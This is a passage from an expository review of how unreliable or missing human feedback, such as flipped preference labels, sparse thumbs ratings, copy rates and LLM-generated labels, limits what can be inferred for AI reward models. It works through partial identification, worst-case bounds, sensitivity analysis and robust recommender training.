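Wu also tested how unstable labels would affect a reward model by randomly flipping some of the labels in HH-RLHF. With 10% flipped, a small model's accuracy on unflipped test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it fell by 4.5. Flipping 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Both results make sense, because random flips pull every preference towards 50% without reversing it. If people prefer a response 70% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, the recorded rate is 66%. Errors that favour one kind of response are more dangerous,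 because they can make the less popular response look like the preferred one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such errors could arise when annotators who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If this raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ in a fraction f of judgements, the overall rate of choosing it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53–47 in favour of the comforting answer, however many annotators the developer hires.

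Shared working conditions would make this shift harder to measure, though they would not enlarge it. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. An estimate from their judgements would be only as precise as one from about 48 independent annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that poor working conditions lead annotators to prefer validating answers, and they propose an audit to test this. They have no direct evidence that it happens to people who compare AI responses. Their case rests on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, and their numbers are illustrative. They mainly predict that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, which only companies with records of individual annotators can test. If choices stayed stable over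 time, after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. But if poor conditions affected everyone equally from the first day, choices would not drift, and the records would look the same as if people simply liked validating answers.

### When an average preference is enough

A developer might reply that this matters little when deciding which of two models to release, because it may be enough to know which one people choose more often, whatever their reasons.

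Zhang and Ranganath formalize this reply. They require a measure of model quality to rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only the *win rate* does both, possibly after rescaling the preference probabilities. The win rate is how often people prefer the model's response to a chosen rival's. Win rate needs no Bradley-Terry model, and developers can estimate it directly by having annotators compare the two models' responses. In the 70–30 example, it depends only on μ, which forced choices identify if the coin is fair.

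The argument works well for a developer who must give everyone the same response and wants to satisfy as many people as possible. The first response is then the right choice in all four populations in the table. If the developer can offer different responses to different people, the right choice depends on the population. Letting users choose a style would satisfy everyone in the second population but achieve nothing in the first.

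In the memory study, participants given ordinary instructions preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7% of the time and the answer without them 41.9% of the time. On average, memory made almost no difference, but only 19.4% of judgements were ties, so most judgements expressed a preference. If those preferences are stable, a switch for turning memory off would be worth building, but the average doesn't show whether they are.

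Win rate also doesn't measure how much people care. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Yet if each reader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time.

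Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the resulting loss can be when each user makes one comparison. Suppose a user picks a response of the highest possible value over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Whatever method the developer uses, there are populations in which the best response has about 2.5 times the average value of the one the method selects, even with unlimited data. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. A defender of win rate could also object that adding up values across people assumes a common scale, which is hard to justify.

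Even a developer who cares only about win rate has to choose which rival to measure it against. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley-Terry, the same model achieves the highest win rate against every rival. Without Bradley-Terry, the best model can depend on the rival. In the earlier cycle, A does best against B, B against C, and C against A.

The average also has to cover the right people and prompts. The developer of a helpful assistant can't get its win rate on provocative prompts from the original HH-RLHF labels, because annotators judged those prompts only for harmlessness.

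## What can be concluded without the assumptions?

A developer who can't defend ignorability can drop it and report every satisfaction rate consistent with the log. Economists call this approach *partial identification*, and the range of values that remains is the *identified set*. The previous section gave an identified set for forced choices, the range of lasting disagreement that could underlie a 70–30 split.

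*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews the method, which Manski began to develop in 1989. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes nothing about why some outcomes are missing.

### The worst cases

In the thumbs example, 10% of users rated, and 40% of their ratings were thumbs up. Let s be the unknown share of the silent users who were satisfied. Then

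satisfied share = 0.4 × 0.1 + s × 0.9

The log contains everything in this equation except s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The share is therefore between 4%, if no silent user was satisfied, and 94%, if all of them were. These are Manski's *worst-case bounds*, and they are 90 points apart because 90% of users stayed silent.

Molinari (2020) proves in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that bounds of this kind are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so a better analysis of the same log cannot narrow the interval.

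Recording the topic doesn't narrow the range. Of the 500 coding answers, 24 received a thumbs up and 420 received no rating, so between 4.8% and 88.8% satisfied the user. For poetry the range is 3.2% to 99.2%. Averaging the two topics gives 4% to 94% again. Adjusting for topic moved the IPS estimate from 40% to 55% only because IPS also relies on the assumption that, within each topic, users who don't rate resemble those who do.

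A developer may be willing to make a weaker assumption, for instance that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The satisfied share among all users is then at least as high as among raters, which raises the lower bound to 40%. The upper bound stays at 94%, because every user who didn't rate could still be satisfied under this assumption.

This is called a monotonicity assumption because it fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. Data in the log can't refute it, but it is weaker than ignorability, which requires the two rating rates to be equal. The public chatbot gives it some support, since crowdworkers liked the unrated messages more than the chatbot's ratings would suggest. In a product where mostly enthusiasts leave ratings, the opposite assumption would be more natural, and the interval would be 4% to 40%.

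| Assumption about who rates | Satisfied share |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 94% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 40% to 94% |
| The same, within each topic | 55% to 94% |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate | 40% |
| The same, within each topic | 55% |

Molinari recommends first reporting what can be concluded from the data alone, then adding assumptions step by step so that readers can see how each one changes the result. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

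### Why a longer log doesn't help

Suppose the developer waits until the log holds 100,000 responses, with 4,000 thumbs up, 6,000 thumbs down and 90,000 silences. The worst-case bounds are still 4% and 94%, because the proportion of silences has not changed.

A confidence interval, by contrast, narrows as the sample grows, because it measures the uncertainty from a finite sample. The usual 95% interval for satisfaction among raters is about 30–50% with 100 ratings and about 39–41% with 10,000. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, both intervals miss the true rate of 66.7%, though the narrower one looks more trustworthy.

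The two kinds of uncertainty can occur together, since a finite log gives only estimates of the worst-case bounds. With 1,000 responses, allowing two standard errors at each end widens the interval to about 2.8% to 95.5%. A longer log would shrink only the margin added for sampling error.

Only a different kind of data, such as a log in which more users leave ratings, narrows the identified set. The worst-case bounds would be 50 percentage points apart if half of all users rated, but 99.4 points apart at the 0.6% rating rate among the software developers mentioned earlier.

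### Bounds from copies

Wang and colleagues model the copy rate m as f × g, where f is the share of users who were satisfied and g is the probability that a satisfied user copies.

Everyone who copied was satisfied, so f is at least m. Without further information, f could be as high as 1. If the developer has grounds to believe that satisfied users copy with probability at least g0, then f = m/g can be no larger than m/g0. So

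m ≤ f ≤ m/g0, with the upper limit capped at 1

This can be enough to rank two kinds of answer. Suppose users copy 30% of lists and 10% of prose answers. The propensity may differ between lists and prose, as long as it is at least g0 for both.

| g0 | Satisfied by lists | Satisfied by prose | Order settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% to 60% | 10% to 20% | Yes, lists satisfy more people |
| 0.25 | 30% to 100% | 10% to 40% | No |

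The order is settled when the lower limit for lists exceeds the upper limit for prose. Here that happens when g0 is above one third, the ratio of the two copy rates. In the earlier example, lists had a copy rate of 36% and prose 6%, so g0 would have to exceed one sixth. Satisfied readers in that example copied prose only 10% of the time. A developer who assumed a g0 of 0.2 would have concluded that lists were better, although both styles satisfied 60% of readers.

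The value of g0 has to come from outside the log. The log implies only that g is at least m, since f can't exceed 1, and setting g0 = m just returns the upper limit of 100%.

### Language models as labellers

Developers increasingly ask a language model to judge whether a response is helpful, toxic or true. The model labels every response, so no labels are missing, but some are wrong. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) work out what can be concluded from such labels about the true share of positives.

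Suppose a model flags 30% of responses as toxic. It might flag 30% of the toxic responses and 30% of the harmless ones, in which case any true share of toxic responses from 0 to 100% would produce the same result. So without further restrictions, the identified set (the true shares consistent with the data) is the whole range.

The interval remains 0 to 1 even if we add the assumption, which seems reasonable, that a model flags toxic responses at least as often as harmless ones, because the two rates could still be equal. Chen and colleagues show that several standard versions of this *weak ordering* fail for the same reason. Requiring a strict difference would barely help, because the difference could be tiny.

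Repeating the question or asking more models doesn't solve the problem either. Research on multiple raters has long obtained a single answer by assuming that raters' errors are independent given the truth. Language models share training data and methods, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore allow any dependence between errors. They prove that, if uninformative labels remain possible, a procedure that always reports an interval and captures the truth 95% of the time must report the full interval from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

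*Calibration* narrows the interval by comparing the model's labels with trusted labels on a separate sample. Suppose the comparison shows that the model flags at least a share *a* of toxic responses and passes at least a share *b* of harmless ones. Let *w* be the share of responses it flags overall and *θ* the true share that are toxic.

- Flagged toxic responses make up at least aθ of the total, so w ≥ aθ, and θ is at most w/a.
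- The model flags at most all the toxic responses and a share 1 − b of the harmless ones, so w ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), and θ is at least (w + b − 1)/b.

The copy bounds are the case where a = g0 and b = 1, because they assume that dissatisfied users never copy. Chen and colleagues' results imply that these bounds are sharp. If 5% of dissatisfied users copied, b would be 0.95 and the lower limit for lists would fall from 30% to about 26%.

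The method was tested on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, catching 79.5% of the toxic ones and passing 87.1% of the harmless ones, which gives an interval of 49.7%–70.7%. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic responses, and its interval is 15.6%–78.9%. Allowing for sampling error in the calibration widens GPT-4's interval to 46.8%–74.4%.

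The width of the interval also depends on what the developer stores. When the researchers kept only the number of models that flagged each response, and not which ones, the interval widened to between 34.8% and 73.1%, because a vote from a reliable model then counted the same as a vote from a poor one.

Calibration adds the assumption that the limits on the error rates also hold for the responses without trusted labels. No flag rate could contradict this assumption when there is only one model and the labels are yes-or-no, but several models might produce intervals that don't overlap, which would show that at least one limit was wrong.

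### What people noticed before they chose

A log of choices can also leave out which options the user considered, known in economics as the *consideration set*. Someone who clicks the first of three answers may prefer it to the other two or may never have looked at them.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. Attention can depend on preference in any way. If people consider at least two of three answers, they must choose their first or second favourite, since they would pick any other answer they considered over their least favourite.

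Little can be concluded without the assumptions. Suppose users choose among three answers and 50% choose A. If every user considered all three, A is the favourite of exactly 50%. If every user considered at least two, A could be the favourite of anywhere from 0 to 100% of users, and we can conclude only that at most 50% rank A last. If users may have considered only one, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences.

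Barseghyan and colleagues can conclude more from car insurance data because they also assume a mathematical form for how people value risk. They studied which deductibles households chose (the part of a claim the household pays itself). Ordinary expected-utility theory with low risk aversion could explain the choices if different households considered different sets of deductibles. For more than three in four households, this explanation works only if they did not consider every available deductible. Earlier studies that assumed households considered every option had often attributed similar choices to implausibly high risk aversion.

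Some economists make enough assumptions to separate attention from preference completely. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) recovers how attention is distributed from ordinary choice data, and in its application it assumes a specific formula for attention. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) allows almost any pattern of attention, but it requires that people switch between any two options at most once as they become more averse to risk, and that the data contain a variable that shifts the appeal of the options without changing people's tastes. Insurance premiums can be that variable, but a free chat assistant has no prices, so its developer would have to find another one.

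### Reward functions that fit equally well

So far the unknown has been a single share, but in reinforcement learning it is a whole *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows, for various kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even when the data is unlimited.

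Suppose people compare three outcomes and always choose the better one. Rewards of 1, 2 and 2.5 then produce the same choices as rewards of 1, 2 and 100. If people sometimes choose the worse outcome, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, we can infer from how often they do so how far apart the rewards are. Choices with mistakes therefore give more information about the rewards than perfect choices, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed model.

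Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. An agent that can pick any outcome will pick the third under either set of rewards. But an agent that must choose between the second outcome for certain and a coin flip between the first and third should take the second outcome under one set, where the flip is worth 1.75, and the flip under the other, where it is worth 50.5.

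Bradley-Terry scores have a similar gap, because adding 5 to every score changes no comparison. This doesn't affect which of several answers scores best, but a developer who wants the assistant to decline when even its best answer is poor needs to know which scores count as poor. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has both an average reward and a spread. Comparisons can't fully determine either one, because every choice probability stays the same if all the averages shift by the same amount, or if all the averages and spreads are scaled by the same factor. The paper proposes also collecting two absolute judgements of each response, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. If rewards follow a bell curve and the thresholds for the two judgements are fixed, the probabilities of a response meeting each threshold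 determine its average and spread.

Moving to a new setting can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose an expert takes an action that succeeds half the time. Demonstrations may show that the action is worth 0.5 on average, but this fits a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure as well as it fits 0 for success and 1 for failure. If a new tool raises the success rate to 90%, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards learned from such data may be essentially unconstrained where the two settings differ.

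### Acting on an interval

Most reward-learning methods handle this ambiguity by picking one reward function that fits and treating it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output whose largest possible error is smallest. When the output is a single number, they prove that this choice is the midpoint of the interval of possible values, so the error is at most half the interval's width.

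Their example is a simulated person with preferences about the objects that a vehicle passes on a road. After six pieces of feedback, the strength of her preference for one driving policy over another could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns 0.20 and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. The true value is 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the interval includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy she prefers.

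In the thumbs example, monotonicity puts the true value between 40% and 94%. The midpoint, 67%, can be wrong by at most 27 points, while the naive estimate of 40% can be wrong by as much as 54. A developer should report the 27-point margin along with the 67%, because the midpoint is a cautious guess and is not known to be more likely than other values in the range.

Decisions often need a different calculation. Suppose a survey shows that the current assistant satisfies 45% of users, and the thumbs data come from a new version that satisfies between 40% and 94%. *Regret* is the satisfaction lost by not making the choice that would have been best.

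| Choice | If the new version satisfies 40% | If it satisfies 94% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version | 45% | 45% | 45% | 49 points |
| Release the new version | 40% | 94% | 40% | 5 points |

The *maximin* rule picks the option with the best worst result, so it keeps the current version. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it releases the new version. Maximin suits a developer for whom any drop in satisfaction would be a disaster. Here it passes up a possible gain of 49 points to avoid a possible loss of 5, which most developers would consider overcautious.

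Manski also considers splitting the population. Under minimax regret, 49/54 of users, or about 91%, would get the new version, which reduces the largest regret from 5 points to about 4.5. A developer with believable probabilities for the values in the interval could instead maximise expected satisfaction, but the decision would then depend heavily on those probabilities, as Morandi and Viswanathan's results did on their priors.

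### Are the bounds too wide to use?

In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran explored worst-case bounds for surveys, and he later judged them too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so don't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

Comparisons between two versions of an assistant have the same problem. Suppose a second version also receives 100 ratings on 1,000 responses, but with 60 thumbs up. Its worst-case bounds are 6% and 96%, compared with 4% and 94% for the first, so the second version could be anywhere from 88 points worse to 92 points better. Most developers would want to conclude that it did better, and they could if they assumed that the imbalance in rating rates was the same for both versions.

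Assumption-free bounds can occasionally settle a comparison when the developer has other data. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (Xu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares recommender systems when privacy rules hide which users bought what, but the shop releases total sales of each item. Suppose system A recommends a lamp to two users, while system B recommends a chair to one and a desk to the other. Each user buys one item. Without sales totals, A's number of correct recommendations minus B's could be anything from −2 to 2. If the totals show that the two users bought one lamp and one item that neither system recommended, A made exactly one more correct recommendation than B, whichever user bought the lamp.

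On real shopping data, the totals narrowed every interval but rarely established which of two personalised systems performed better. On a measure that rewards placing the purchased item near the top, they identified the better system in 14 of 168 settings with about 20,000 users and in none of 81 settings with about 100,000 users.

Manski argues, in reply to complaints about wide intervals, that the width accurately reflects how little can be learned from the data. In the thumbs example, the assumption of ignorability narrows a 90-point interval to a single figure without any further evidence from the log. The width therefore shows a developer how much of the original estimate came from the assumption.

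The reply is correct, but no one has to take the endpoints seriously. For satisfaction to be 4%, every satisfied user must have left a rating, while only about 6% of dissatisfied users did. For it to be 94%, every dissatisfied user must have left one, while only about 4% of satisfied users did. Both scenarios are hard to believe given how often users ignore thumb buttons. A developer can reasonably exclude such extremes by limiting how far the two rating rates may differ, as long as they report that limit alongside the resulting interval.

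## How far does the answer move when an assumption is slightly wrong?

In the thumbs example, the satisfaction rate is 40% if ignorability holds, but could be anywhere from 4% to 94% without that assumption. Most developers would believe something in between, such as that pleased and displeased users are somewhat unequally likely to leave a rating. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the developer sets a limit on that difference, calculates the range of satisfaction rates that remain possible, and then relaxes the limit step by step to see how quickly the range widens.

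### A limit on the hidden confounder

A widely used version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Tan introduced in 2006. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, state it in two parts. There is some hidden factor U, and ignorability would hold if the log recorded U as well as X. And U changes the odds of feedback by at most a factor of Λ, so that

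1/Λ ≤ odds of feedback given X and U ÷ odds of feedback given X ≤ Λ

Setting Λ = 1 brings back ignorability. The model doesn't restrict what U is, so it could be a deadline, a mood or the user's satisfaction itself.

The rating rate in the thumbs example is 0.1, so the odds of a rating are 1/9. With Λ = 2, every user's odds lie between 1/18 and 2/9, so their probability of rating is between 5.3% and 18.2%. A rating's IPS weight, the number of responses it stands for, could therefore be anywhere from 5.5 to 19. For any Λ, the weight lies between 1 + 9/Λ and 1 + 9Λ.

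The weights also have to average 10, because the 100 ratings together stand for 1,000 responses. At Λ = 2, the satisfaction rate is lowest when each of the 40 thumbs up has the minimum weight of 5.5. They then stand for 220 satisfied users, and the 60 thumbs down stand for the other 780 at a weight of 13 each, which is within the limits. The rate is highest when each thumbs down has the minimum weight. The thumbs up can't all have the maximum weight of 19, because that would leave only 4 for each thumbs down, which is below the minimum. The thumbs down must stand for at least 60 × 5.5 = 330 users, so at most 670 are satisfied. The satisfaction rate is therefore between 22% and 67%.

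| Λ | Probability that a user rates | Weight of one rating | Satisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% to 14.3% | 7 to 14.5 | 28% to 58% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 5.5 to 19 | 22% to 67% |
| 3 | 3.6% to 25% | 4 to 28 | 16% to 76% |
| 10 | 1.1% to 53% | 1.9 to 91 | 8% to 89% |

As Λ grows, the interval approaches Manski's worst-case bounds. In the earlier case, satisfied users rated 6% of the time, dissatisfied users rated 18% of the time, and the true satisfaction rate was 66.7%. That case requires a Λ of about 1.98, so the interval for Λ = 2 barely contains the true rate. Λ limits how far each user's odds of rating can be from the average, so the odds for two users can differ by a factor of up to Λ².

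The averaging rule noticeably narrows the interval. An earlier method let each weight vary freely within its limits and then divided by the sum of the weights, which gives 16% to 70% at Λ = 2. Dorn and Guo tightened such intervals with *quantile balancing*, an extra constraint on the weights that is equivalent to the averaging rule when the log has no useful features. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) shows that the resulting bounds are sharp.

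### Where a conclusion gives way

Suppose a developer will rebuild the assistant unless it satisfies more than half of its users. The naive estimate of 40% favours rebuilding. But the top of the interval reaches 50% at a Λ of about 1.28, when satisfied users rate 8% of the time and dissatisfied users 12%. At higher values of Λ, the log is consistent with more than half of users being satisfied. A gap of that size in rating rates is plausible, so the case for rebuilding is weak.

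Recording the topic doesn't make the answer much more robust. It raises the estimate to 55%, which suggests that most users are satisfied, but the lower end of the new interval falls to 50% at a Λ of about 1.25.

Some comparisons hold under larger departures from ignorability. Thumbs up made up 80% of the poetry ratings and 30% of the coding ratings. Even if the hidden factor works in opposite directions for the two topics, poetry keeps the higher satisfaction rate until Λ reaches about 2.1. This is encouraging for reward models, which often need only the order of two kinds of response. With just 20 poetry ratings, though, sampling error would add considerably to the uncertainty.

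### How large should Λ be?

The logged data can't determine Λ, because they are compatible with every value from 1 upwards. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023), which applies the model to missing data, describes the difficulty of defining a plausible range for Λ as a weakness of the approach. It also notes that the intervals depend on a correct model of the ordinary propensity.

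Jin and colleagues calibrate Λ by leaving out each recorded feature in turn, seeing how much the estimated odds change, and assuming that the hidden factor matters about as much. In the thumbs example, leaving out the topic gives every answer a propensity of 0.1. Restoring it changes the odds by a factor of 1.7 for coding and 2.7 for poetry. A developer who believes that no hidden factor matters more than topic could therefore set Λ to 2.7. With topic recorded, this puts the satisfied share between 31% and 79%.

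This calibration can mislead developers who record few of the relevant factors. If the log contained only the day of the week, leaving it out would hardly change the odds, and the procedure would suggest a Λ near 1. The developer would then assume almost no hidden confounding, even though most of the relevant factors are hidden.

Outside evidence is a better guide. If users of the public chatbot described earlier felt the same way about its unrated messages as the crowdworkers did, then satisfied users rated 3.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 11.7%. Those rates require a Λ of about 2.6, which gives an interval of 18% to 73% in the thumbs example. That Λ may still be too small for another product, or for the same product a year later.

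A small experiment can serve the same purpose. Suppose a developer surveys 200 randomly chosen users, all of them reply, and 55% are satisfied, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%. Λ must then be at least 1.4 to reach 55%, at least 1.2 to reach one end of the interval, and at least 1.7 to reach the other. Jin and colleagues did something similar with a US job-training programme that had assigned eligibility at random. They chose the smallest Λ for which the sensitivity model's lower bound did not exceed the experiment's lower bound.

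A developer with such a survey already has a direct estimate for the users it covered, so the calibrated Λ is useful mainly for other periods or products. There, the developer has to assume that hidden confounding is no stronger than it was among the surveyed users.

### Training against the worst propensities

*Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this model to training recommender systems. Its example of a hidden confounder is a user's finances, which affect both the products the user sees and how the user responds to them. The paper's *Robust Deconfounder* trains a recommender to perform well under the worst propensities that Λ allows. Training alternates between changing the weights, within their limits, to raise the loss and changing the recommender to lower it.

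A benchmarked version compares the new recommender with an existing one. It uses the weights within the allowed range that maximise the new model's loss minus the old model's. Keeping the old model would make this difference zero. If the maximum difference is negative, the new model has the lower loss under every set of weights in the range. Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough data, the new model then also has the lower true loss, which they call a "no-harm" property. The proof assumes that the true propensities lie within the bound.

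The recommenders were trained on ordinary user data and tested on items that researchers had assigned to users at random. The table shows how often a recommender ranks an item the user liked above one the user disliked, averaged over users, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDebias learns its weights from a small set of ratings for randomly assigned items.

| Method | Songs | Coats | Short videos |
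|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| IPS, worst-case | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| IPS, benchmarked | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| Doubly robust | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.661 |
| Doubly robust, worst-case | 0.679 | 0.680 | 0.679 |
| Doubly robust, benchmarked | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| AutoDebias | 0.728 | 0.686 | 0.688 |
| AutoDebias, worst-case | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.696 |
| AutoDebias, benchmarked | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

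Sensitivity analysis improved every method on every dataset, usually by one or two hundredths. But AutoDebias without sensitivity analysis beat the robust versions of both IPS and the doubly robust method on all three datasets, which suggests that the few randomised ratings it uses helped more than a worst-case guarantee.

Ding and colleagues also simulated a hidden confounder by deleting between 10% and 80% of the positive ratings from the song data. Their methods kept their advantage at every level of deletion, and in most cases it was largest when 80% were missing.

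The gains for worst-case IPS are hard to interpret. Its limits apply to each weight separately, with no averaging rule, and the loss uses squared prediction errors, which are never negative, so the worst case gives every rating its maximum weight. With propensities of 0.16 and 0.04 and Λ = 2, the weights rise from 6.25 and 25 to 11.5 and 49. One rating still counts for about four times as much as the other, so the best-fitting recommender would hardly change.

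In practice, the weights move gradually and may not reach their maximum, and Ding and colleagues found that they moved more for popular items. That may have helped, but it doesn't protect against the worst case. The benchmarked version makes more sense because the difference between two models' losses can be positive or negative, so the weights rise where the new model does worse than the old one and fall where it does better.

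Ding and colleagues tuned Λ using 5% of the randomised data, and left estimating it automatically to future work. A developer without randomised data would have to choose Λ some other way.

### Can one bound fit every user?

Later researchers have mostly criticised the bound itself. *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that worst-case training is valid only if the true propensity is within the assumed distance of the estimated one. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the bivariate normal model, correctly object that worst-case training cannot guarantee unbiasedness, but their own guarantee needs a much more specific assumption than a limit on the odds.

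Another approach infers the hidden confounder from the pattern of items each user has seen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, show that this may not be enough even if the inference succeeds. Suppose a hidden group makes up half of all users but only 20% of those who saw an item, and 60% of the users who saw the item liked it. If everyone in the group who saw it liked it, then so did half of the other users who saw it, and 75% of all users would like it. If nobody in the group liked it, then 75% of the others who saw it did, and 37.5% of all users would like it. The paper prints a range of 33% to 78%, but its formula gives 37.5% to 75%. Both ranges include 50%, so the data don't show whether most users would like the item.

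*PUID* (Li, 2026) argues that a single Λ is too loose for some users and too tight for others. If a system has a detailed profile of one user and almost nothing on another, hidden factors probably matter more for the second, so the same limit would overcorrect the first user's data and undercorrect the second's. Li therefore estimates a separate limit for each user-item pair.

The estimate relies on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Li calculates how much the recorded features reduce uncertainty about whether a user sees an item, and assumes that hidden features of the same kind reduce it in proportion. The formula therefore assigns a larger limit where recorded features predict exposure better, which contradicts the method's motivation that hidden confounding should be weaker there.

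Li tested the proportionality assumption by hiding some of the features in a film-rating dataset. The ratio of recorded to hidden information was positive in all 16 settings. Li takes this as support, but the ratio could hardly have been negative, because extra information can never increase entropy on average. For user features, the ratio ranged from 0.12 to 33, which is far from constant. The formula also replaces one unknown number with two, the weights that the developer must choose.

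In Li's experiments, personal limits usually did somewhat better than a single limit. Ding and colleagues' method also looked weaker in these experiments. On the song data, the doubly robust recommender scored 0.613 without sensitivity analysis and 0.609 with worst-case training. On short videos, the benchmarked version improved the score used above from 0.747 to 0.764 but lowered a measure of the top 50 recommendations from 0.674 to 0.636. That drop does not contradict the no-harm theorem, which concerns the average loss, but it would matter to anyone who sees only the top of the list.

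### Sharper methods for choosing actions

The most careful recent work concerns *policy learning*, which uses past records to decide whom to give which treatment. The usual approach assumes ignorability. Kallus and Zhou earlier replaced that assumption with the marginal sensitivity model and searched for the policy with the best worst-case result. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) criticises their search as unstable because it relies on weights that can become very large. Jin and colleagues say the method's bounds are also too loose, which makes the resulting policies overcautious.

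Both teams derive formulas for the exact worst case at a given Λ, so a computer no longer has to search for it. Hess and colleagues' estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples and handles more than two treatments. Both methods still need a value of Λ as an input.

Jin and colleagues show that relaxing the ignorability assumption can change whom a policy selects. In the job-training data, a policy based on ignorability would have trained nearly everyone. As Λ rose, the recommended policy narrowed to people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a US preschool programme, the policy based on ignorability would have enrolled no children, while the robust one favoured children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers.

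No published work appears to apply the marginal sensitivity model to reward models for language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) comes closest. It estimates the rewards of answers together with how rational different people's choices are, and constructs confidence intervals for the rewards. These intervals reflect only sampling error, not hidden confounding.

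The sensitivity model would be fairly simple to apply to thumbs ratings, since the log shows who rated. A developer could report a range for each kind of response and the Λ at which two kinds might switch rank. The model is harder to apply to a log of copies, because that log doesn't show the ordinary propensity from which Λ measures departures.

### Small errors in the model of choice

Even if everyone responds, a reward model depends on an assumption about how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when that assumption is nearly right. They inferred rewards from demonstrations, in which a learner infers a person's goal from how the person performs a task. To isolate the effect of a wrong human model, they assumed that the correct one would determine the reward uniquely.

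Hong and colleagues first prove that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of their behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

Suppose users set a slider between 0 and 1 to show how formal they want answers to be, and a developer assumes that they pick a point near their true preference. One user picks 0.731, so the developer infers that this user likes fairly formal answers. But suppose people who like very informal answers occasionally set the slider within a millionth of 0.731. They do this so rarely that it hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet they make up almost everyone who lands in that tiny band. The developer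 should therefore have inferred that this user likes informal answers.

Such a habit has to coincide exactly with the choices in the dataset, which is why Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. Their second theorem excludes it by requiring *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Each choice then points towards one region of rewards, with no second peak like the one the odd habit creates. Under this condition,

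expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the situations people encounter. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

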